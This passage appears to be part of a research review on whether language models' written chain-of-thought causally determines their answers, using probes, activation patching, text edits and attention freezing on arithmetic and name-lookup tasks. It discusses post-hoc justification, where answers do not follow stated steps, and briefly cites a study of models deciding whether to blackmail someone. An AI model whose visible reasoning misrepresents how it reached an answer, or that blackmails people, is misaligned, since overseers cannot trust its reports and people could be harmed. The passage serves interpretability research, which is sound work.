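| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 17.8% | 28.9% | 29.9% | 22.0% |

In all nine models, A and B first pass 90% on level 3 in the equations that state them, but C never passes 90%. Kudo and colleagues suggest that models may save effort by not deriving values they don't need. The figures from before the trace give this limited support. In the three general-purpose Qwen models, C is almost as readable as B, and in the 32B model slightly more so. Since C reaches 64% even though it is never used, a similar figure for B is not evidence that the model is preparing its answer. In the other six models, B leads by 7 to 13 points, so they may be somewhat more selective, but C's different position in the problem could also explain the gap.

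The larger difference between B and C appears during the trace, where accuracy for C in Qwen2.5-7B falls to 23.7%. The model evidently doesn't carry C forward in a form that a probe can read. But part of the difference comes from the format, because the trace includes B but not C.

The probes, rather than the model, may be computing some of the half-readable values. Kudo and colleagues cite research that found models encode the size of a number linearly. If the hidden state after "B=2+3" encodes the 2 and the 3 this way, a linear probe can partly add them itself, so its accuracy would overstate what the model had computed.

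How much a model computes while reading a problem also depends on the answer format in its examples. When the examples skipped all the steps and stated only "A=6", Qwen2.5-7B got 77.8% of the same kind of problem right, so most of these problems do not strictly require a trace. Before the answer began, probes could read A with 40.8% accuracy and B with 69.1%, compared with 17.9% and 50.5% when the examples showed a full trace. The model apparently does more of the work in advance when it has no steps to write. With a short trace of just "B=5, A=6", it solved 99.5% of the problems, and probe accuracy before the trace was 34.8% for A and 69.7% for B. These results are a reason for caution about the very low 17.9%, which comes from one unusually explicit format. Replacing the three matching examples with 50 varied ones made hardly any difference.

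Llama3.2-3B does not always write the value that probes can read from its hidden states. In one problem, B was 4, but the model wrote 0, a digit from the question. In such cases, probes had often picked up the right value at an earlier position. The researchers speculate that the model confuses computed digits with copied ones because it represents them so similarly.

### Patching one equation at a time

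The patching experiment used 2,000 level 3 problems. For each one, the researchers ran the model on a second problem with a different answer and saved the model's hidden states. All level 3 problems have the same layout, so the tokens of the two runs line up. They then divided the states into a grid, with each cell covering one equation and four neighbouring layers, and patched one cell at a time. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so there are seven cells per equation.

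The researchers fixed the receiving run's text up to a chosen point and let the model generate one token. They did this for the "5" of "B=5", the "5" of "A=1+5" and the "6" of "A=6". A patch succeeded if the model wrote the digit that appears at the same place in the source run. The paper shows the success rates as colours on a scale from 0 to 1 and describes the pattern in words.

The "5" of "B=5" depended on the trace's copy of "B=2+3" and hardly at all on the question's. The "5" of "A=1+5" changed only when the patch was at "B=5", not at either copy of "B=2+3". Kudo and colleagues infer that the model takes this 5 from the result it has just written rather than redoing the sum. The final answer depended strongly on states in the later part of the trace and only slightly on those in the question.

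They call the pattern a recency bias, the preference for recent text described in the worked example. From this and the probe results, they conclude that the traces are faithful, meaning that the final answer comes from the written steps.

The other models showed a broadly similar pattern, but the question's influence on "B=5" varied. It was close to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B, and weak in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the Yi, Llama and Mistral models. The probe results would suggest nearly the opposite. Before the trace, probes could read B with 50% to 67% accuracy in the first three Qwen models, but with only 29% to 37% in the Yi, Llama and Mistral models. The effect in those models may have come from the digits 2 and 3 rather than an already computed 5, since patching the whole equation changes the digits as well as any result computed from them.

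### Which patches could have succeeded

The paper's own illustration of the method shows a difficulty with the results for the final answer. The two runs are:

| | Source run | Receiving run |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A=1+B, B=2+4; A=? | A=2+B, B=1+3; A=? |
| Copied equations | A=1+B, B=2+4 | A=2+B, B=1+3 |
| Value of B | B=6 | B=4 |
| Final sum | A=1+B, A=1+6 | A=2+B, A=2+4 |
| Answer | A=7 | A=6 |

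Suppose the researchers patch the states of "B=6" into the receiving run at "B=4", and the model uses them as a program would use an overwritten variable. The receiving run adds 2 to B, so it should answer 8. But the experiment counts only the source run's answer, 7, as a success, so it would record a failure even though the patch had the effect that the variable account predicts.

The table below applies the same reasoning to every equation in the trace. Its predictions are inferred from the design, not taken from results.

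| Equation patched in the receiving run | Answer if the model uses the patched content | Counts as a success? |
|---|---|---|
| B=1+3 | 2+6=8 | No |
| B=4 | 2+6=8 | No |
| A=2+B | 1+4=5 | No |
| A=2+4 | 1+6=7 | Yes |
| A= (just before the answer) | 7 | Yes |

Usually, only patching the last two equations can produce a 7, because only they bring over both numbers from the source run or its finished answer. The occasional exceptions occur when both problems add the same number to B. So for the final answer, the experimental design alone could produce much of the recency pattern, and early equations would appear not to matter even if the model relied on them heavily.

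Scoring 8 as the counterfactual answer would remove this problem but probably not change the outcome much, because the text held fixed repeats the old value of B right before the answer, as in the worked example. The paper also reports how often patches left the answer unchanged, which helps separate patches that had no effect from patches that changed the answer. However, a changed answer could be either 8 or a random error.

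The success of patches just before the answer is also partly guaranteed, because the upper-layer state at "A=" already holds the prediction of the 7. The success at "A=2+4" is therefore the informative result for the final answer. It shows that the model uses the equation with the numbers filled in rather than going back to "A=2+B" and "B=4".

The criterion is good for testing a different question, whether the model fixes its answer before the chain of thought. If the source run had settled on 7 while reading the question, its states there might carry the 7, and patching them could make the receiving run answer 7 as well. This rarely happened, which is evidence against an answer fixed in advance, but only to the extent that the question's states could change the answer despite "A=2+4" in the text. The result agrees with the probes, which found almost no sign of A in the question. Kudo and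 colleagues limit the conclusion to tasks that need step-by-step work, because models can sometimes settle the answer before the chain of thought on tasks that rely on recalled facts.

### Where the recency finding holds up

The other two target digits don't have this scoring problem. The "4" of "B=4" depends on both numbers in "B=1+3", and patching that equation changes both, so a model that used the patched equation would write the source run's 6. The equation appears in both the question and the trace, and each patch changed only one copy. The model followed the trace's copy in both cases, so its preference for the more recent copy is real.

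The 4 in "A=2+4" depends only on the value of B. If the patch at "B=4" works, the model should write "A=2+6", and 6 counts as a success. This is the fairer test proposed for the worked example, where the text is fixed only up to "A=1+". The patch changed the digit, so the sub-answer behaves like a variable at the next place where the trace uses it. The results for the final answer couldn't have shown this.

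It is less certain how much of the effect comes from stored states and how much from the digit itself. In its summary of the recency pattern, the paper reports each equation's success rate for its best group of layers. That group may be the lowest layers, where a patch is close to a text edit. The failures are more convincing, because patching "B=2+3" in the question had almost no effect on "B=5" in Qwen2.5-7B at any depth.

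Holding the text fixed also limits what "the question barely matters" can mean. The trace begins by copying the question's equations, so the question normally determines what those copies contain. The researchers supplied the copies ready-made, which removed that influence. They measured the question's direct influence on a later digit once the text in between is fixed, and they explicitly leave aside how the question shapes the trace.

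If the model continues freely after a patch, the effect of changing an early step should carry through to the answer, even though each step depends only on the equation or two before it. In the example, patching "B=1+3" in the trace would lead the model to write "B=6", then "A=2+6", and then the answer 8.

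## Multi-hop lookup: patching one stated step and predicting the new answer

Kudo and colleagues fixed the text between the patched equation and the digit they scored, so an early step couldn't affect the answer by changing the steps in between. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (September 2026) instead patched one step of a trace, let the model write the rest, and checked whether it reached an answer they had worked out beforehand. In their puzzles, the model has to look up names rather than add numbers.

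### A puzzle made of invented names

Each puzzle gives facts of the form "the r of X is Y", where X and Y are invented words, so the model can't know the answer from training. The question links two to six of these facts, and each link is called a hop. A three-hop puzzle of this kind could look like this:

```
Facts:      The tutor of Bram is Velk.
            The rival of Velk is Osmi.
            The guard of Osmi is Tarn.
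            The rival of Dulo is Fenn.
            The guard of Fenn is Quib.
            The guard of Pesh is Yorl.

Question:   Who is the guard of the rival of the tutor of Bram?

Trace:      The tutor of Bram is Velk.
            The rival of Velk is Osmi.
            The guard of Osmi is Tarn.
            Answer: Tarn
```

The last three facts are irrelevant to the question as it stands. They matter once a patch puts a different name into the trace, because the model then needs facts about that name to continue.

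| Patched step | Name in the trace | Patched name | Remaining lookups | Counterfactual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Velk | Dulo | rival is Fenn, guard is Quib | Quib |
| 2 | Osmi | Pesh | guard is Yorl | Yorl |
| 3 | Tarn | Quib | none | Quib |

In general, if $r_k$ is the relation at hop $k$ of $n$ and the patch replaces the name at that hop with $e'_k$, the counterfactual answer is

$$y^*_k = r_n(\dots r_{k+2}(r_{k+1}(e'_k)))$$

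At the last step there is nothing left to look up, so the model only has to copy the patched name.

### The patch and the criterion for success

For the first step of the example, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model solves the original puzzle and writes its own trace. The researchers locate the tokens of "Velk" in the first step.
2. They run the model on a counterfactual puzzle, in which the tutor of Bram is Dulo, and save the hidden states at "Dulo" in the same step.
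3. They return to the original run and replace the states at "Velk", at one layer, with the saved ones.
4. The model continues freely, and they compare its final answer with Quib.

The receiving run still contains the word "Velk" in the trace and the fact that Velk is Bram's tutor. To reach Quib, the model has to use the patched state even though both conflict with it.

The model is much less likely to answer Quib by accident than to just get the puzzle wrong, because it has to pick up Dulo from the patched state, find Dulo's rival among the facts, and then find that rival's guard. If the researchers had measured a drop in accuracy instead, they could not have distinguished a patch that delivered the name Dulo from one that only scrambled the model's record of the puzzle.

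As in the worked example with B=5, the result is ambiguous. The source run's own answer is also Quib, so the patched state might have carried the finished answer instead of the name Dulo. This is unlikely at layer 8, because eight layers leave little room for several lookups in a row. For the last step, the two possibilities are the same.

### Results for Qwen3-4B

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. It includes results for a text edit, in which the researchers changed the written name instead of the name's hidden states.

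| Intervention | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text edit of the stated step | 88.2% |
| Patch at the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch at the stated step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Same source states at random positions | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has written its answer | 0% |

More than three quarters of the stated steps behaved like program variables. The random-position control shows that location matters. Some of the 11.3% in that control may come from the model using the patched name, since it can attend to a state that carries "Dulo" at any position. The 0% from patching after the answer was almost inevitable, because a transformer doesn't change tokens it has already written. That control mainly checks that the procedure and scoring work.

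In the other control, patching in states from an unrelated puzzle made the model answer with the foreign name in only 1% to 15% of cases.

Patching the prompt fact redirects the model 83% of the time, which serves as a practical ceiling because that patch acts on the original source of the information. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that stated steps carry about 96% of the achievable effect, although dividing the two headline figures gives 93%. Either way, the stated step has nearly as much influence as the fact behind it, even though the original fact, which names Velk, is still in the prompt. Patching the question had little effect in Kudo and colleagues' experiment, probably because they supplied the later text, whereas here the model can write new steps from the altered fact.

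The margin of error on the 76.9% is 2.8 points. Together with the item-by-item comparison below, this implies about 850 patched steps. They come from 224 runs, or 3.8 steps per run. If puzzles of two to six hops were equally common, they would average four steps, so the count probably includes last steps, where copying is enough. Steps from the same run are not independent, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger than 2.8 points.

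### The layers at which the model reads a step

The effect disappears near the middle of both networks, at layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and layers 12 to 16 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's limit for country capitals was nearer the top third.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports a similar range of layers in a task without name chains, where a model keeps track of which files in a small file system are locked. When a Qwen3 model was answering a question about a lock, patching the token that stated the fact had the largest effect up to layer 14. In higher layers, the effect was largest at the question's tokens and finally at the last token before the answer, as the information moved towards the position where the model produces its answer.

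### Does the text edit overstate the model's reliance on its steps?

The text edit succeeded 11.4 percentage points more often than the patch. Each step received both interventions, so differences in difficulty between puzzles can't explain the gap. Only the edit succeeded in 111 cases, and only the patch in 14. If the two were equally effective, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in $10^{15}$ times. For the easiest items, the gap grew to as much as 20 points.

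Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane attribute this gap to text edits, which they think overstate how much the model relies on its stated steps. This matters beyond their puzzles because text edits are the usual way to test whether a trace affects an answer. But the gap could also arise because a patch at layer 8 leaves the keys and values of the lowest eight layers unchanged, so they still come from "Velk". If later tokens get the name from those layers, the model does rely on the stated step, and the patch doesn't detect that reliance.

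The 11.4-point gap between text edits and layer-8 patches can't measure how much text edits overstate the model's reliance on the stated step, because the gap depends on which layer is patched. A layer-0 patch amounts to a text edit, so it should succeed about 88% of the time in the lookup puzzles. The rate is 77% at layer 8, and the effect is gone by layer 20. A comparison at layer 20 would therefore imply that text edits overstate reliance by almost their entire effect, which is implausible.

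The paper's interpretation has some support. If the gap came only from the lower layers, moving the patch from layer 8 to layer 4 should close a good part of it, but the effect at layer 4 was only slightly larger. The incomplete patch could still explain the whole gap if most of the missing effect came from the lowest four layers. This is possible because finding the next fact mostly means finding another occurrence of the same word, which may not need much processing.

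*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) tests a more complete replacement. Li gave models a rule, such as that an order may be cancelled only while it is pending, along with the order's status. After the model had read both, Li replaced the keys and values of the status at every layer but kept those of all later tokens. When Qwen3-8B had to decide at once, its answer did not follow the new status, because the later tokens already held a conclusion based on the old one. When it reasoned in writing first, its answer followed the new status every time. Written reasoning apparently makes the model look up the status again, and the replacement had left no old copy at that position. This makes the incomplete-patch explanation more plausible but doesn't settle it, because the status was part of the prompt, the decision had only two outcomes, and the result varied strongly between models.

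Patching layers 1 to 8 together would be a more direct test, and the combined effect could well be larger than the single-layer results suggest. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports that, for the MLP layers involved in recalling facts, patching several neighbouring layers at once typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. In the lookup puzzles, though, such a patch would replace nearly everything that a text edit replaces. If it closed the gap, we would conclude that the model reads part of the name in the lowest layers, and so still relies on the step.

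Text edits can also understate a step's influence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted sentences into the traces of models deciding whether to blackmail someone. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from repeatedly sampling the model at that point in the trace. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. They also changed the final decision much less. Models often ignored the foreign sentences or soon wrote something that overrode them. An edited lookup step is similarly foreign, since "The tutor of Bram is Dulo" contradicts a fact in the prompt. This may explain some of the 14 steps where only the patch worked. The edit put a visible error into the trace, which the model could notice and correct, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did in Tan's word problems, while the patch left the words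 unchanged.

The patch result is therefore best taken as a lower estimate of how often Qwen3-4B uses a stated name. A successful patch also shows that the model used the information in the hidden states from layer 8 upwards, even though the text still gave the old name.

### Longer puzzles and the smaller model

For Qwen3-1.7B, the patch succeeded at 54.8% of the stated steps. The rate fell from 68% in two-hop puzzles to 30% in six-hop puzzles, while Qwen3-4B's rate stayed fairly level. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the smaller model's traces become less faithful as the reasoning gets longer.

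*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) found the opposite with text edits. Jia and Mu changed one step in a correct trace by Gemma-2-9B, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (where the model is usually right), 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). GSM8K received different kinds of edits from the other two, but the pattern remained when they changed only numbers, which led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems. The model could solve easy problems without the altered step but had to build on it in hard ones. By that logic, six-hop puzzles should show more dependence on the trace than two-hop puzzles.

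Jia and Mu, however, counted any wrong answer as a sign that the error had spread, even if the model followed the altered step and then made another mistake. In the lookup puzzles, that model would count as a failure because it wouldn't reach the predicted name. A longer puzzle gives the model more chances to make such a mistake after the patch.

A rough calculation shows how much later lookup errors could matter. The researchers could use 120 of 250 runs from Qwen3-1.7B. If the others failed only because of lookup errors, solving 48% of puzzles with two to six lookups corresponds to getting about 83% of individual lookups right. At that accuracy, the patching success rate would fall from 68% at two hops to about 49% at six, even if the model took up the patched name equally often in both. This would account for half of the observed fall. The true share is probably smaller, because the usable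 runs are puzzles the model had already solved once. Later errors affect text edits too, so comparing edits and patches separately for each puzzle length would help to isolate them.

The choice of layer may also contribute. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) changed one relationship word in short family stories and used patching to follow its effect on the model's answer about how two people are related. In longer stories, models generally began moving information from the changed word to other positions at earlier layers. If Qwen3-1.7B does the same in longer puzzles, a patch at a fixed layer reaches less of that information at six hops than at two. But their models had to answer immediately, combining all the relationships in one pass, whereas each step of a written trace needs only one lookup, however long the puzzle is.

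The selection of runs also complicates the comparison between models. The researchers could use 224 of 250 runs from Qwen3-4B, almost twice as many as from the smaller model. The smaller model's usable runs probably contain more short puzzles, which raises its average because its success rate is highest on those. For long puzzles, the direction of the bias is unclear, because the successful runs may be those in which the model followed its written steps carefully or those in which it had another way to reach the answer. Comparing the models only on puzzles that both solved would remove part of the problem.

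### Other model sizes and other tasks

Two models are too few to establish a trend with size. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen3 models with text edits whose correct consequences were also known in advance. Each model first wrote a structured intermediate result, such as a completed marking scheme or a line-by-line record of what a program does. The researchers then changed an entry and asked for the final decision again. The table shows how often the decision matched the edited version.

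| Model | Marking chemistry answers | Checking claims | Checking statements against tables | Tracing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 78% | 59% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 41% | 49% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 57% | 60% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86% | 60% | 71% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 12% | 77% | 17% |

From 1.7B to 4B, the rate rises in three of the four tasks, which agrees with the results on the lookup puzzles. Above 4B, the trend differs by task. In marking, the score is the sum of the entries, so a model that adds them correctly will follow an edit. In code tracing, a capable model can work out the result from the program and ignore the edited record. Somov and colleagues conclude that scale helps mainly when the model needs the intermediate result to reach its decision.

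Whether a model needs written steps for a lookup puzzle also depends on the model. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a table of possible answers for each hop and told it to answer immediately. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop problem correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop problems. The stated steps in a short puzzle could be optional for such a model, so we can't assume that the 76.9% for Qwen3-4B holds for much stronger models.

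Invented facts have a similar limitation. They ensure that the answer can come only from the prompt, but with ordinary questions a model may also remember the answer from training. Greenblatt found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could, without writing any steps, answer 60% of two-hop questions about real facts, such as who won a prize in a year that the model first had to work out. Such knowledge could weaken the effect of a patched name. Even for Qwen3-4B, the result depends on the task and the method. *Bypassing the Rationale* gives the model a score of zero on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, using a different measure.

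Mouseli and Moayedi's file task is closer to practical use because the model has to act on a situation that keeps changing. They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reasoning written for a history in which one file had the opposite lock setting. Both models acted on that reasoning, even though their prompts contained everything needed to see that it was wrong. The experiment replaced text, so it doesn't show which hidden states the models used. It does show that somewhat larger Qwen models also depend on a stated value, and that they do so in a task without invented names.

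## Three-digit addition: when an intervention changes how the model computes

The facts in the lookup puzzles were invented, so the model couldn't recover the right name from memory after a step had changed. With simple sums, it can recompute the right value at almost any point. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger’s CoT* that this changes what an intervention measures, because a model may stop using a step once someone has altered it. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, on adding two three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model may be able to solve it without writing any steps, so it is unclear whether it uses the steps it does write.

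### The trace and its five steps

When asked to add stepwise, the model splits the second number into hundreds, tens and units and adds them one at a time. Its wording varies a little between runs, so Kang and colleagues fixed one format and filled it with 256 different pairs of numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace ends like this:

```
Breakdown       111 + 435 = 111 + 400 + 30 + 5
Summation 1     111 + 400 = 511
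Summation 2     511 + 30 = 541
Summation 3     541 + 5 = 546
Final 1         So the sum is 546.
Final 2         In final, output only "546".
```

The model then writes 546 once more as its answer to the user. The experiments test the five steps below the breakdown.

Each problem has a partner, such as 111 + 535, that differs only in the hundreds digit of the second number. The altered values come from the partner. In this example, 511 becomes 611, so the counterfactual result of Summation 2 is 641.

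### Changing one number in the text

In the first experiment, the researchers changed one number that a step uses, kept the rest of the preceding text the same, and let the model write the step's result. For Summation 2, they changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30" and checked whether the model wrote 641 or 541. The model followed the altered value 39.3% of the time on average across the five steps, and 21.1% of the time for Summation 2. Even at Final 1, where the model just has to copy the total from the line above, it followed the altered total only about half the time.

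Kang and colleagues conclude from Final 1 that, at least half the time, the model had settled its answer independently of the trace. The result doesn't establish this, because "541 + 5 =" still appears right before the altered total, and the model could get 546 from that one easy addition at that point.

On many individual problems, the model gave substantial probability to both the original and the altered total, so the 50% also doesn't mean that it ignored the trace on half of the problems and used it on the others. The researchers infer that a step usually has some influence on the result, as do other sources.

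One such source is a second copy of the same number. In the example, 511 appears as the result of Summation 1 and again at the start of Summation 2. The researchers changed different combinations of numbers and measured how often the model wrote the counterfactual result of Summation 2.

| Numbers changed in the text | Counterfactual result |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both copies of 511 | 100% |
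| "111 + 400" in Summation 1 | 0% |
| Second 511 and "111 + 400" in Summation 1 | 52.7% |
| Second 511 and "111 + 400" in both places | 58.8% |
| First 511 and "111 + 400" in both places | 19.5% |

If both copies are 611, the model always writes 641, even though the question and the equation "111 + 400" contradict that total. If the copies differ, it usually writes the right number. The answer to the user follows the same pattern. Changing the total in Final 2 alone never altered that answer, but changing it in both Final 1 and Final 2 altered it 99.2% of the time.

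The table also suggests that the model uses the question when the copies disagree. Changing only the second 511 gives 21.1%, and changing everything in the trace that conflicts with it gives 19.5%. If the model always followed one part of the trace or the other, these rates would add up to 100%, but they add up to 40.6%. Kang and colleagues think that in most of the remaining cases the model works backwards from the final sum to the intermediate sum, which would be post-hoc reasoning. But 541 is also 111 + 430, so the model could compute it from the question without using the final answer, 546.

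In an ordinary run, the two copies always agree, so the 100% may describe normal behaviour better than the 21.1%. Errors that a model makes itself are also more likely to be consistent throughout a trace. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, an earlier training stage of a model produced traces for 100 additions, ten of which ended in a wrong answer. Given these ten traces in full, the final version of the model repeated the wrong answer on seven and gave the right one on three.

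### What the model writes after an error

Next, the researchers altered each of the 256 traces at 12 positions, one at a time, and let the model continue freely after each change, which gave 3,072 continuations. Two people read 60 of them and agreed on four categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, then labelled the full set.

| Category | Example | People (60) | Automatic (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|
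| Correction: the model points out the error and fixes it | After "112 + 100 = 812", it writes "Wait" and changes the result to 212 | 44 (73.3%) | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: the error reaches the answer | 352 + 70 becomes 822, and the answer is 827 instead of 427 | 2 (3.3%) | 11.7% |
| Recovery: an extra step cancels the error | 252 + 175 starts as 252 + 500, and the model subtracts 325 | 6 (10.0%) | 15.7% |
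| Override: the steps reach a wrong total, but the model states the right one | For 148 + 753, the steps reach 601, and the model says the sum is 901 | 8 (13.3%) | 6.0% |

The 60 samples come from only five sums, which may explain why the two columns differ. The researchers also adjusted the labelling instructions until Claude's labels matched the human labels on 57 of those same 60 samples, so this agreement isn't an independent check. Jia and Mu, who also used a Claude model to label altered traces, repeated the labelling of 15,336 continuations with four versions of the instructions to see how much the wording affected the labels.

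Kang and colleagues count correction and follow-through as signs of genuine reasoning, and recovery and override as signs of justification. But they warn that a visible correction is hard to interpret. The model may have checked the step itself by comparing 812 with the result of 112 + 100, or it may already have had the final answer and found that 812 would not lead to it. It could write "Wait" in either case. The correction also comes after the intervention, so it doesn't show what role the step would have played in an undisturbed trace.

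The evidence for justification is also less certain than the labels suggest. In the recovery example, 325 is the difference between 500 and 175, so the model needs only the second number in the question to repair the step, not the total, 427. The override example is stronger evidence, since 901 can't come from a trace that has just reached 601, but the model may have added 148 and 753 at that moment rather than before it began the trace.

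A common test of faithfulness is to insert an error and count every return to the original answer as a sign that the trace didn't matter. In these data, that test would group the corrections, which are the largest group, with the overrides. The same problem arises with models other than GPT-OSS-20B. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the traces of a range of open models. The models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors, sometimes openly and sometimes without comment.

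### Patching Summation 2 layer by layer

The text edits show that the model often avoids an altered number, but not where in the network this happens. Kang and colleagues therefore left the text "511 + 30" in place and, one layer at a time, patched the hidden state at the second 511 with the state at 611 from the partner problem. Patches in layers 5 to 19 of the model's 24 mostly produced 641, while patches in lower or higher layers mostly produced 541.

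Other experiments also showed the failure in the highest layers, but not the one in the lowest layers. In the lookup puzzles, a text edit worked better than a patch at layer 8, perhaps because the patch left the old name in the lower layers. For these sums, a patch worked better than a text edit.

The researchers' explanation is that the early layers compare the number with the rest of the trace and mark a mismatch, and that the model then relies less on the marked number. A patch in the middle layers comes after this comparison and replaces the hidden state with one that has no mark.

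A follow-up experiment patched all layers up to a chosen depth together, which removed the old number from the lower layers. If a middle-layer patch had worked only because later tokens could still attend to the old number in those layers, the combined patches should have failed. Instead, they produced nearly the same pattern as the single-layer patches. The researchers infer that the mark develops in the altered number's own hidden state, around layer 4 or 5.

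A text edit and a deep combined patch both put 611 into the lower layers, but the model computes the states in different contexts. After a text edit, the model processes 611 in a trace that still contains 511 one step earlier. The patched states come from a trace that is consistent with 611 throughout. They may work better because they carry no sign of a mismatch, as the researchers propose, or because they contain extra information from the partner problem that supports 611.

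As in the worked example with B=5, they might even contain the source run's finished result, which here is also 641. A partner such as 111 + 545 would rule this out, because its result for Summation 2 is 651.

Some independent evidence supports an early comparison. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged parts of number sequences and then restored individual hidden states. In the first layer of a ten-layer transformer, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as patching an undamaged one. By layers 3 and 4, the undamaged positions mattered more. Yet they trained this model only on undamaged sequences, and it still recovered when they disabled all eight attention heads in a single layer. The model may therefore be able to recover without a dedicated error detector if it can get the same information from several sources.

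Kang and colleagues also looked for the mark directly. Other researchers had found a direction in hidden states that makes reasoning models backtrack more often. Subtracting this "doubt" direction at layer 12 raised the counterfactual rate for an altered Summation 2 from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random directions had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between altered and unaltered states was small and nearly at right angles to the doubt direction. Subtracting doubt may therefore make the model generally rely more on what it has written, rather than remove a specific mark. Kang and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

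A signal that reveals an error may also have little effect on the reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that hidden states indicate when a trace is going wrong, but that changing this signal did not redirect the reasoning. Replacing states in wrong traces with states from correct ones left accuracy at only 35% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 33% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

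### Holding the attention pattern fixed

If the model relies less on an altered number, its attention should change. Each attention head passes position $i$ a weighted mix of the values $v_j$ stored so far,

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ says how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$. Together these weights form the attention pattern. Freezing the pattern means taking the weights from another run while the current run still supplies the values. An altered 611 then still contributes its own content, but with the weight that the other run gave to the number in its place.

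The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers ran 20 new addition problems without changing anything and saved the attention patterns.
2. They altered the input to Summation 2 in the same 20 problems and saved those patterns too.
3. They ran the original 256 problems with the altered number in the text and imposed the undisturbed patterns, one at a time. This gave 5,120 runs.
4. They repeated this with the patterns from the disturbed runs.

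The fixed format makes this possible, because corresponding numbers stand at the same positions in every trace.

| Attention pattern | Counterfactual result |
|---|---|
| The model computes its own | 21.1% |
| From undisturbed runs | 73.3% |
| From disturbed runs | 14.7% |

The disturbed patterns serve as the control. They also come from other problems, so imposing them should disrupt the computation in a similar way. If this disruption alone made the model follow altered numbers, the rate in the last row would also be high, but it is slightly below the rate for a model free to adjust. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the altered step and shifts its attention away from it. If they are right, the model relies a good deal on the second 511 in ordinary runs, and editing the text hides that reliance.

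The control is strong evidence that the differences in attention patterns matter, but "recognises" is a stronger claim. A head that detects matching numbers will behave differently when one is 511 and the other is 611, without any separate judgement that the trace contains an error.

The experiment combines attention from a consistent trace with values from an inconsistent one, which the model never does by itself, so the 73.3% is also not a direct measurement of an ordinary run. The frozen attention pattern also prevents the model from giving more weight to the question or the first 511. The experiment shows that 611 usually prevails when the model cannot turn to other sources, but the model may still use several sources at once in an ordinary run.

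Freezing can itself damage the computation. At Summation 1, disturbed patterns often made the model write numbers that were neither the original nor the counterfactual result. At Final 1, both kinds of frozen pattern lowered the counterfactual rate below that of the text edit alone. The researchers suggest that the model has more ways to reach the original total than the altered one, so general damage is less likely to prevent it from reaching the original. Undisturbed patterns raised the counterfactual rate at most steps, and Summation 2 is among the clearest cases.

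It is unclear how far the percentages generalize. When the researchers repeated the text edits with other instructions, and with a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, most steps followed the altered value either almost always or almost never. The smaller model followed its steps more often than GPT-OSS-20B did.

### Self-repair

Similar compensation can occur inside the network when a researcher disables a component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads that help GPT-2 small, an early language model, write the right name when completing sentences such as one in which John gives a drink to Mary. Disabling all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

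Self-repair hides the model's dependence on the three heads, which look almost unimportant when tested alone. Gong and colleagues guard against this by measuring the importance of every other component before and after removing the main ones, and looking for increases. Changing both copies of 511 is a similar test for a written trace, because changing either one alone has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families. Its strength varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the effect of the component they had removed, so researchers can't add a standard correction for it.

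Whether backups really switch on is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually weakened and reversed the main signal that four models use to judge statements true or false. They measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict and found

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the main signal, from 1 in a normal run to −1 when fully reversed. A component that switches on should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise. Most contributions instead changed along a straight line, and 68 of 81 components had a slope $\gamma_r$ clearly different from zero. Those with a negative slope already push against the main signal in a normal run, and weakening that signal reduces their opposition.

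If addition traces work in a similar way, the model would be applying the same fixed rule to an unusual input when a number is altered, so it would be misleading to say that it adopts a new mechanism. The low rate after a text edit would still understate how much the number matters in ordinary runs.

### Dormant pathways and unnatural states

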